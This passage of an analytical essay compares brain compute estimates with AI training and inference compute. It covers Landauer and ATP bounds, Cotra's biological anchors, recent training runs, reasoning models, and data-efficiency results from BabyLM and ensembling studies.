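Carlsmith's limit method starts from the brain's energy use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3e-21 joules, so the brain can't erase more than about 7e21 bits a second.

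The upper limit on what the brain can do, calculated from its energy supply and temperature, does not set a minimum for a machine. A brain that wasted nearly all its energy would have the same limit, because the calculation uses only those two quantities. A program that did the same tasks differently might need very few operations.

The limit on erasures doesn't directly limit FLOP either. An ordinary addition erases information, because the sum 7 could have come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for those steps. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano thinks reversible programs need only modest extra computation and most of the difficulty is in building the hardware. He therefore doesn't think the energy needed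 to erase bits can, by itself, limit the FLOP/s required to match the brain. For example, if proteins could multiply large matrices reversibly, a brain could do a lot of useful arithmetic while erasing almost nothing.

A limit of 7e21 FLOP/s also requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for each useful FLOP. Christiano expects that most experts in physics, chemistry and computer engineering would find it extremely unlikely that it erases fewer. An ordinary computer can use energy to force its parts into a known state before the next step, but a reversible computer can't, so its designer has to account for every physical detail that might affect the result. If the brain did this in warm, wet tissue, it would be far more impressive than any other biological machinery he knows of.

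Christiano is more confident in an argument based on the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that cells break down for most of their energy. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 1e20 ATP molecules a second, and Christiano would be very willing to bet that it needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Together these imply that the brain does the equivalent of at most 1e19 FLOP/s, and Christiano is very confident that matching its abilities takes no more than 1e20. The argument relies on a judgement about how efficient biological machinery can be. It gives a lower limit than Landauer's principle because 20 watts divided among 1e20 molecules a second is 2e-19 joules each, about 70 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

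### Reading the input and storing knowledge

A few lower bounds hold for every program, but they are very low. A machine has to take in whatever information affects its answer. If each of N inputs can change a circuit's output, the circuit needs at least N − 1 gates, because each gate combines at most two signals into one. Similarly, a program that works only by arithmetic needs at least N − 1 FLOP to combine N numbers, because each FLOP turns two numbers into one.

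Christiano estimates that a spike carries about 10 bits if its timing matters to the nearest millisecond. If each of the million fibres in each optic nerve fires ten times a second, the two eyes send 2e6 × 10 × 10, or 2e8, bits a second. That is about 6 million 32-bit numbers a second, and combining them takes about 6e6 FLOP/s. This is about 160 million times less than 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for what is probably enough. The true floor is probably lower, because most tasks don't depend on every bit the eyes send.

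Better proofs of the existing kind would hardly help. If someone proved that seeing needs 4n gates, like the function that holds the record, the lower bound would be 8e8 gate operations a second. That is less than a millionth of 1e15 FLOP/s, even if each gate operation counted as a whole FLOP.

Christiano also estimated that the brain moves about 1e9 bytes of information a second between distant regions. A simulation of the brain would have to move at least that much, but a program that works differently could move much less.

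The amount a system knows sets a lower bound on its memory. Suppose a system can answer K yes-or-no questions, and no answer gives any clue to the others. There are 2^K possible sets of answers, and a memory of fewer than K bits has too few states to represent each set differently. Byrnes estimates that the brain holds 10 gigabytes of distinct information, or 8e10 bits. If he is right, a machine with all of one person's knowledge needs about that much storage.

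Researchers have measured how much information language models can store per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could hold about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them because they contain no patterns. They measured about 3.6 bits per weight.

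Storing 8e10 bits at 2 bits per weight would take 40 billion weights. A standard network uses every weight for each word-fragment, at about 2 FLOP per weight, so each fragment would take 8e10 FLOP. Writing ten fragments a second, which is faster than people talk, would take 8e11 FLOP/s, or about 4e11 at 3.6 bits per weight. These rates are 1,250 and about 2,250 times lower than 1e15 FLOP/s. Byrnes's later limit of 100 gigabytes would raise both rates tenfold.

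Neither figure is a true floor, because the measurements show what particular training methods achieved, and a 16-bit weight could in principle store up to 16 bits. Knowledge requires storage, but how much arithmetic it requires depends on the design. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each fragment. A program could even keep its facts in an ordinary database, where finding one takes a few memory look-ups and almost no arithmetic.

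### Is the brain nearly optimal at anything?

The proven lower bounds are too low to support an argument for a high minimum. Christiano instead argues from the variety of tasks that brains can do. If the list of tasks is broad enough, and a machine has to be as useful as the brain on every input the brain might meet, he thinks the list will probably include a task that takes up a large part of the brain's resources and that the brain does fairly efficiently. By this he means that, on some inputs, the brain's method uses no more than 10 to 100 times as much compute as the best possible method. A machine that could do everything on the list would have to do that task too, so it couldn't need much less compute than the brain.

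Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, the task uses half of that, and the brain's method takes 100 times as much compute as the most efficient method. The minimum for the task is then 5e12 FLOP/s. This is 1/200 of the brain's total, but almost a million times the floor from reading visual input.

Christiano draws his evidence from computers, and expects that many programs on a 1960s machine, such as those for sorting, were close to optimal. Sorting is a good example because a minimum can be proved. To sort 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs, any program needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977. But the proof covers only programs that compare items. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how many there are of each and list them in order without comparing any pair.

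Christiano also points to SAT, the version of 3-SAT with no limit on the length of a condition. Trying all 2^n settings of the variables is very inefficient, but computer scientists broadly agreed that no method does much better on every input. Brunner and colleagues report that this belief has been neither proved nor refuted, because the new algorithms work only when conditions have a fixed maximum length. Christiano's example therefore still holds for practical purposes, though it rests on opinion, whereas the sorting example has a proof.

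The inference from computers to brains is harder to defend. Programmers in the 1960s chose their sorting methods because they were efficient. Natural selection also favoured efficiency, since brains use a lot of energy, but it favoured methods that save energy and space in neurons. Those methods may be inefficient on a chip, as the chess results suggest.

Christiano's argument also depends on a long list of tasks, which makes it likely that a brain does at least one of them nearly optimally. One such task might be responding exactly as that brain would to arbitrary patterns of light. If the brain's wiring is partly random, it may be impossible to predict the responses with much less computation than the brain uses. But nobody needs a machine to do this, and Christiano asks only for performance as useful as the brain's. The list is much shorter if it includes only work that people would pay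 for. His claim is therefore plausible for the full range of things a brain can do, but less so for jobs such as writing software or refereeing papers.

To support the claim, researchers would need to find a useful task and show that it occupies much of the brain, which they can't yet do even for labelling pictures. They would also need evidence that no program can do the task with far less compute. A proof would be best, but it would probably have to cover only certain kinds of program, as the proof for sorting does. Without a proof, it would help if the compute needed for the task stopped falling at around a hundredth of what the brain uses, despite an effort like the one people have put into chess.

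No single task can refute the claim, because Christiano needs only one task that fits it. A series of tasks that occupy much of the brain but take a machine thousands of times less compute would make the claim less likely. A machine that did everything people do on, say, 1e11 FLOP/s would refute it most decisively, though Christiano's supporters could still reply that the brain itself does far less than 1e15 FLOP/s.

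## Does brain FLOP/s measure the cost of running an AI or of training it?

A brain's FLOP/s figure is a rate, so it corresponds to the compute needed to run an AI (inference). Training ends, so its compute is a total, measured in FLOP. Calculating a total from a rate requires knowing how long the computation lasts.

The image classifier in Carlsmith's example needs 1e11 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, and its training took about 1e19 FLOP. A machine that fast could also do the training, but it would take 1e8 seconds, or about three years. A V100 running at full speed would finish in just over a day. Carlsmith also mentions DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played about five million games during training but only has to play one to beat an opponent afterwards.

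A brain learns while it runs. Carlsmith's range for the brain includes an allowance for learning, so each second at 1e15 FLOP/s covers both what a person is doing and what they learn from it. Most AI systems keep their weights fixed after training. Running them therefore takes no compute for learning, but they can pick up new things only from the input they are given.

### Two routes from 1e15 FLOP/s

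The most direct way to turn a brain's rate into a training total is to multiply it by the length of a childhood. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did this as part of a forecast for Open Philanthropy that drew on Carlsmith's work. She allowed about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, for a person to go from infancy to peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

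The other route starts from how developers train language models. Suppose a model uses 1e15 FLOP/s while it writes ten tokens (word-fragments) a second. Each token then takes 1e14 FLOP. At the usual 2 FLOP for each parameter, or weight, the model has about 5e13 parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter, which makes 1e15 tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to adjust it. That comes to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

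6 × 5e13 parameters × 1e15 tokens = 3e29 FLOP

The second total is 300,000 times the first, although both start from the same rate. Almost all of the difference comes from the amount of experience. At ten tokens a second, processing 1e15 tokens would take 1e14 seconds, or about three million years, which is 100,000 times as long as the childhood in the first route. The remaining factor of three is the extra computation for adjusting the network, which Carlsmith's figure for the brain already includes.

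The first calculation assumes that a machine can learn as much from a second of experience as a person does. The second assumes that the model needs as many FLOP/s as the brain, that it uses every parameter for every token, and that the 20-token rule still holds for a model this large. The writing speed is probably its least certain input. At 100 tokens a second, the same FLOP/s could support only 5e12 parameters, and the training total would fall a hundredfold to 3e27. Neither calculation shows that the trained system would match a person.

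Uncertainty about the brain's rate also affects the language-model total more than the lifetime total. The lifetime total rises in proportion to the rate, but the language-model total rises with the square of the rate, because a larger model also needs more text.

| Rate, FLOP/s | Lifetime route, FLOP | Language-model route, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 3e25 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 3e29 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 3e33 |

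These totals also let us estimate how many copies of the model a developer could run after training it. To finish 3e29 FLOP in four months, or about 1e7 seconds, a developer would need machines that together perform 3e22 FLOP/s. The same machines could then run 30 million copies of the model at 1e15 FLOP/s each.

### Cotra's formula

Cotra wanted to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Epoch AI describes the brain as a proof of concept in her approach. Because there is no single obvious answer to how much compute went into "training" a human brain, she worked out several answers and gave each a probability.

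Her main estimates use a formula with three parts:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience at human speed. Cotra centred it on 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than evolution's.

The part in brackets is the number of samples the model must learn from, and P is its number of parameters. Cotra used the ratio of compute to parameters in existing networks to estimate P at about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K and α come from trends in how much data networks of different sizes need. α is about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many samples.

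H, the horizon length, sets how long each sample is. Cotra defined it as the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can be scored almost at once. An AI that runs a company might need years of experience before anyone could tell whether a change in its strategy had helped.

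Cotra's example of an AI that learns to learn shows how the formula works. She asked what it would take to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, because people need a few hours to get good at a new game. She also assumed a model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP/s and 3e9 parameters. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5e10 samples, so the total is

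1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At Cotra's price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the training would cost about $200 million. She thought this could explain why nobody had built such a model by 2020.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She argued that it could be long because a transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do, and the standard training method needs far more examples than a person does. The AI might therefore have to acquire a better way of learning during training, as animals did through evolution. Evolution selected animals by how they fared over a lifetime, and it might likewise take months or years of experience to tell which of two AIs learns better.

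She also gave reasons for a shorter horizon. Human overseers can reward steps they expect to help later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, reached a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre long-term strategy.

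Real training probably mixes short and long samples, and the average depends heavily on the mix. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, each ten times the last. In one mix, 80% of the samples have the shortest horizon, 80% of the rest have the next shortest, and so on, which gives an average of 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average rises to 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody has measured which share is right for human-level work, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that horizon length is quite hard to use for numerical predictions of training compute.

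People also confuse Cotra's horizon, which concerns how often a model gets useful feedback in training, with a newer measure that has a similar name. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, argues that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But a model can learn mostly by predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take hours, which is one of the ways Cotra thought short horizons might turn out to be enough.

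### The six anchors

Cotra used the formula for four of her estimates, or anchors, and took two more directly from biological totals. The medians below are hers, and all are based on 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Compute of one brain while growing up, adjusted upwards | 1e27, later 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
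| Genome | Formula, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, 9 hours to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Compute of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that training would take even more than the evolution anchor suggests.

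Secondary accounts sometimes give numbers that differ from Cotra's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 1e45, 10,000 times her figure. *Biological Anchors*, a summary from 2022, gives the same evolution figure as Cotra but puts the three neural-network anchors at 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36, all lower than her medians.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performs 1e4 FLOP/s. With 1e21 such animals alive at any time, their nervous systems together perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Neurons have existed for about 1e16 seconds, which gives a total of 1e41 FLOP. She expected engineers to need much less, partly because evolution used far larger populations than a search needs and because luck often decided which animals survived. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about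 1e23 FLOP, which is the amount Cotra's estimate assigns to one hundredth of a second of evolution.

The genome anchor also assumes that an AI must learn how to learn over years of experience, but that it has only about 7.5e8 parameters to set. The human genome has about that many bytes, and evolution produced the brain by adjusting only those. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that could be generated from so few parameters. If they could, training the model that learns video games would have cost less than $3 million, and she thought someone would probably have done it already.

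The brain's FLOP/s affects every anchor except evolution. If it were ten times higher, the lifetime and genome anchors would rise about tenfold. The neural-network anchors would rise about 60-fold, because Cotra assumes that a model with more FLOP/s also has more parameters and so needs more samples. Going from a short to a long horizon raises the median by seven orders of magnitude, about as much as going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP/s. Better neuroscience could therefore remove only part of the uncertainty in Cotra's estimate.

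The lifetime anchor's median is 1,000 times the plain product of 1e24. Cotra called the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary, but she had several reasons for making one. Existing models needed more experience than a person gets. By her estimate, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a head start, such as a sense of what faces look like, that an AI would have to acquire. She also compared training an AI to manufacturing an object, and running the AI to the object's daily energy use. In a brief survey by Paul Christiano, human inventions used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

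She then raised the median again, to 1e28 FLOP, because companies could already afford training runs near the low end of her range. She reasoned that if transformative AI had needed only as much compute as AlphaStar, or even a few hundred times more, someone would have paid for it. She gave totals below 1e23 FLOP almost no chance and reduced the probability of anything up to 1e27.

### Real training runs and the lifetime anchor

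Since then, developers have used far more compute than one brain performs in 32 years. GPT-3's training took about a third of 1e24 FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at around 1e25 to 4e25, and the first model above 1e26 in its data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. As of July 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates was Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP. The largest runs for language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Newer models may have used more, but Epoch AI can estimate only those with enough public information. It labels its figure of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4, for example, as speculative.

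Grok 4's training therefore used about 500 times the plain lifetime total, and it did not produce an AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. This is strong evidence that 1e24 FLOP was not enough to train such an AI with the methods of the early 2020s. It is weaker evidence against Cotra's version of the anchor, because Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is half her first median and a twentieth of her second.

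Cotra's medians also assume 2020 algorithms, and newer ones need less compute. A fair comparison uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain per year, which compounds to a factor of about 240 over the five years up to Grok 4. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would count as about 1.2e29 in 2020 terms, more than ten times Cotra's later median. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain depends on the scale and the model used for comparison, so the adjustment could be much smaller. Even the full adjustment leaves part of Cotra's lifetime distribution untested, because that distribution has a long tail of higher values.

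The plain lifetime total may have failed because the brain performs more than 1e15 FLOP/s, which would make the total too low. This can't easily account for all of the difference. For one lifetime to equal Grok 4's training, the brain would have to perform 5e17 FLOP/s, five times the top of Carlsmith's range. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used only five lifetimes' worth of compute, and a modest inefficiency would explain the rest.

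Another explanation is that current algorithms waste compute, mainly because they need so much more experience than a person does. If so, 1e24 FLOP could be enough with the right method, and the large runs only show that nobody has found it. A success at around 1e24 FLOP would confirm this explanation, but a failed run can't refute it because each run tests only one method.

Evolution may have done part of the training before birth. The genome's 750 megabytes limit how much information evolution could pass on, but the search that produced it could still have taken an enormous amount of compute. If researchers can copy evolution's contribution by hand, as they might with a good network design, it may add little to the training total. If they have to repeat the search, the total could approach the evolution anchor. The lifetime and evolution totals are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so assuming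 that evolution did some of the training hardly narrows the estimate.

Jacob Cannell has argued that the lifetime comparison works better than this suggests. He ranked brains by their lifetime compute and neural networks by their training compute, and found that the order roughly matched their abilities. He estimated about 1e17 operations for a honey bee, 2e22 for a raven, 3e23 for GPT-3 and 1e25 for a human. His estimate for the parts of the human brain that handle language was 1e24, so it would be unsurprising that GPT-3 was fluent in language but lacked a person's other abilities.

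The ranking explains a lot with one number, and it gives the lifetime anchor more credit than Cotra's 5% does. But it requires comparing the abilities of ravens and language models, and there is no common scale for them. Cannell also expected that some new algorithms would be necessary, so a model that passed 1e25 without matching people wouldn't refute him. Among the best models, more compute doesn't always mean better performance. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI had missed algorithmic improvements its competitors had made. Those competitors use a lot of compute on experiments to find such improvements, and the total for the final training run doesn't include that compute.

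### Thinking for longer instead of training more

The training total also depends on how much compute the finished system is allowed to use for each answer. A reasoning model makes another pass through the network for each token of working it writes. If reasoning makes a model's output 30 times as long, the model uses about 30 times as much inference compute with the same parameters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this approach arrived around 2024 and notes that Cotra's model did not measure it.

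Extra compute at run time can make up for a weaker system, much as examining more positions raised Stockfish's rating in Hippke's chess tests. Converting between training and run-time compute for language models requires both the estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold gain in training compute and a figure for how much more compute each answer takes, which varies with the model and the question.

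The trade also depends on how often people use the model, because a developer trains it once but runs inference for every answer. Suppose a model with 1e11 parameters can match a model trained with ten times as much compute by writing 30 times as many tokens. Under the 20-token rule, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters.

| | Smaller model that reasons | Larger model that answers directly |
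|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.2e24 FLOP | 1.2e25 FLOP |
| Each token of finished answer | 6e12 FLOP | 6e11 FLOP |

The smaller model uses less compute overall until it has generated about 2 trillion tokens of finished answers, after which the larger one would have used less. The factor of 30 is an assumption, and a lower factor would raise the break-even point.

Longer thinking has limits, though. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes research in which people usually did better on hard tasks when they had more time, while AI systems stopped improving on tasks that were too hard for them. A model that lacks a necessary skill may not be able to compensate by writing more.

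Developers can also use inference compute to improve training. Cotra described a method in which a model works through a hard problem in many short steps and then trains to give the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games similarly, by searching through possible moves and training its network to predict the results of the search. A decision that seems to need a long horizon can then be learned through a series of short training tasks. The compute used for the search counts towards training, even though it is used to run the model.

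Reasoning could greatly reduce the 3e29 FLOP from the language-model route if the machine still has to run at 1e15 FLOP/s. Suppose it still produces ten tokens of finished answer a second but writes 30 tokens for each one. It then has to write 300 tokens a second, so each can use only a thirtieth as much compute, and the model can have about 1.7e12 parameters. Training it under the 20-token rule would take about 3e26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training. For the smaller model to be as capable as the original, reasoning would have to make up for a 900-fold cut in training compute, far more than the tenfold estimate for reasoning.

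## Do machines need more compute because they learn less from each example?

The two estimates of total training compute that start from 1e15 FLOP/s differ by a factor of 300,000, mostly because one assumes a childhood of experience and the other assumes millions of years. Language models are trained on far more words than any person hears. But training compute is the number of words multiplied by the computation per word, and a brain may use more computation per word than a machine does.

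### How many words does a person get?

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put a loose upper limit of about a million words a month on the speech a child hears. That makes 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years might reach 400 million. Children who grow up around much less talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five. Frank extrapolated all these figures from samples, so they are rough.

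He compared them with the training text of language models, which developers count in tokens. GPT-3 trained on 5e11 tokens, and a leak suggested that a later company's model had trained on 3.6e12. The ratios look like this:

| Person | Words | GPT-3's tokens per word | Later model's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6e6 | 80,000 | 600,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 6e7 | 8,000 | 60,000 |
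| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 4e8 | 1,250 | 9,000 |

Tokens include punctuation and parts of words, so the table somewhat overstates the gap. Frank put it at three to five orders of magnitude.

Newer estimates of the gap between the words children hear and the words models train on are no more precise, partly because many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) put it at three or four orders of magnitude in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) put it at five or six in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. They estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while models train on "trillions". Five orders of magnitude above 1e8 words is 1e13, so their lower figure fits only models trained on about ten trillion words. Frank (2025), in a talk summary titled *Bridging the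 data gap between children and AI models*, put the gap at no less than three to four orders of magnitude and sometimes as many as six. The calculations below use 1e8 words for a person and 1e13 tokens for a large model.

Some of the gap may reflect how much the models end up knowing. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much of some kinds of knowledge as any one person. If the text a learner needs grew in proportion to what it learns, this breadth would account for a factor of about 100 in the gap. Frank adds that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help, so the two groups' scores are hard to compare. He still expects fairer tests to leave a gap, because adults pass most of the tests that models take and have encountered far less language than the models have.

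### Compute per word

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 1e12 active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) needs 6e12 FLOP for each token it trains on. Training it on 1e13 tokens takes 6e25 FLOP. If a new method could teach the same model equally well from a single pass through 1e8 tokens, training would take 6e20 FLOP.

The finished model would use about 2e12 FLOP per token in both cases, because answering a question doesn't require processing the training text again. Poor sample efficiency (learning little from each example) therefore raises training compute but not necessarily inference compute.

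Developers sometimes train a smaller model on more data so that it takes less compute to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report that they may use 2,000 tokens per parameter, where the usual rule suggests 20. A model with 1e11 parameters and 2e12 tokens takes 1.2e24 FLOP to train, and so does one with 1e10 parameters and 2e13 tokens. The smaller model takes a tenth as much compute to run, but it will probably be somewhat less capable, since the 20-token rule is meant to give the best result for a given amount of training compute.

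The brain complicates the idea that learning from less data takes less compute. If it performs 1e24 FLOP in 32 years and encounters 1e8 words, it performs 1e16 FLOP per word, about 1,700 times the model's 6e12. The model is trained on 100,000 times as many words but uses only 60 times as much compute in total. Training GPT-3 took about a third of the brain's 32-year total, even though it used 5,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters words. Brains might need less data because they do more computation on each example.

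But most of the brain's 1e24 FLOP has no obvious connection with words. The same total covers seeing, moving, keeping balance, recognising people, planning and sleeping. At 150 words a minute, 1e8 words take 4e7 seconds to hear, which is 4% of the 32 years. Byrnes also guessed that only about a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 can do. Leaving out the other activities gives much lower figures:

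| What counts towards each word | FLOP per word |
|---|---|
| Everything the brain does in 32 years | 1e16 |
| The whole brain, only while words arrive | 4e14 |
| A tenth of the brain, only while words arrive | 4e13 |
| Training a model with 1e12 active parameters | 6e12 |

The lowest figure for the brain is only about seven times the model's, and it depends on the 1e15 FLOP/s estimate. Across Carlsmith's range, that lowest figure runs from 4e11 to 4e15 FLOP per word, so the brain might use less computation per word than the model.

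The answer depends on how much the brain's work when it isn't taking in words helps it learn language. People remember conversations and think about them later, which could amount to training on the same words again. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in data-efficient training, once used this argument to defend training models on the same text many times. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that the organisers gave no justification for the argument and that it relies on strong assumptions about how children learn. Nobody has measured how many times a brain in effect reuses a sentence, so the 1e16 figure is best read as an upper limit for a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s.

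### Training on a child's worth of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has invited researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. Since the second round, entrants have been able to choose their own text. The third round added a limit on the total number of words a model can read during training, counting repeats, of about ten times the full allowance.

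One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps" do. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Bazin and colleagues collected the results:

| Model or people | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 0.75 |
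| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| Individual people | – | About 0.9 |
| People's combined judgements | – | 0.96 |

GPT-BERT scores close to individual people on this test, and training on ten times as much text raised its score by only 0.05. Models do much worse on some constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "the dog that can bark is asleep" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb and asks "is the dog that can bark asleep?" A learner who moved the first suitable verb would say "can the dog that bark is asleep?" GPT-2 models did little better than chance at questions of this kind, and training on 50 million words helped no more than training on 10 million.

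*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, so models probably don't need trillions of extra words to learn basic grammar. But all the entries scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, which tests language understanding. In a separate study, which won an award from the organisers, models trained on 100 million words were also far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

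Progress between rounds has been uneven. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new ten-pass limit as a baseline for 2025. In the 100-million-word track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, higher than the 58.4 averaged by the winning new entry for those tasks. In the 10-million-word track, the winning entry scored 58.3, slightly above the best baseline's 57.3.

These models also use very little compute. The 100-million-word baseline has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training it took roughly 1.2e18 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in 20 minutes. That is about 1e10 FLOP for each of the 100 million words, thousands of times less than the lowest figure for the brain in the table above. BabyLM models get a child's amount of language but far less computation, so their failures don't show that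 100 million words are too few for a machine.

The contest offers only mixed evidence that more compute would help. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found a strong relationship between training FLOP and average score. After the organisers limited repeated passes through the same text in 2025, they found no strong relationship in either main text track. Much of the earlier benefit may have come from those extra passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules for the fourth round leave compute itself unrestricted partly because entries seem unlikely to exceed the computation available to a child.

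### Spending compute to save data

Kim and colleagues tested the tradeoff between compute and data more directly. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, about as many words as a 20-year-old has heard, and looked for the best model they could train with no limit on compute. They scored each model on how well it predicted text it had not seen.

Training on the same text more times or enlarging the model eventually stopped helping, because the models began to fit accidental details of the training text. The researchers reduced this problem with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Models that start from different random weights tend to learn different patterns,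 so together they can learn more from the same text.

The best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models and estimated that this factor could rise to at most 5.17. They expect the advantage to persist with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens and describe their fits as noisy.

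This saving takes a lot of compute. Under the usual rule, 200 million tokens would call for a model of 10 million parameters, while the ensemble's five models have 7 billion between them. If each is trained on the text about 16 times, as the researchers' rule for tuning ensembles suggests, training all five takes about 11,000 times as much compute as one pass with the small model. The ensemble's extra compute is smaller relative to the standard recipe in their comparison, which also repeats its text and uses models larger than the small one. Even so, a fivefold gain makes 200 million tokens worth about a billion, while GPT-3 had 500 billion. That closes the gap by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, out of the three to five in Frank's estimate.

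An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process each token. To avoid this, the researchers had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth as much compute to run. Most of the extra compute therefore went into training, which is where a developer would use it to make up for poor sample efficiency.

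They reduced the amount of training data by more when they gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single version trained on 73 billion tokens. But the single version used an earlier team's training settings. Better settings and repeated training on the same text had already raised one model's average on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so ensembling produced only part of the gain. Llama had also been trained on a lot of other text before the experiment.

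*NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026), a newer contest, reports a bigger effect in training from scratch. Entrants get a fixed 100 million tokens of text and try to learn as much as possible from them, with speed a secondary concern. The company claims that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens. If this tenfold reduction in data holds up, it closes one order of magnitude of the gap, but most of the gap remains.

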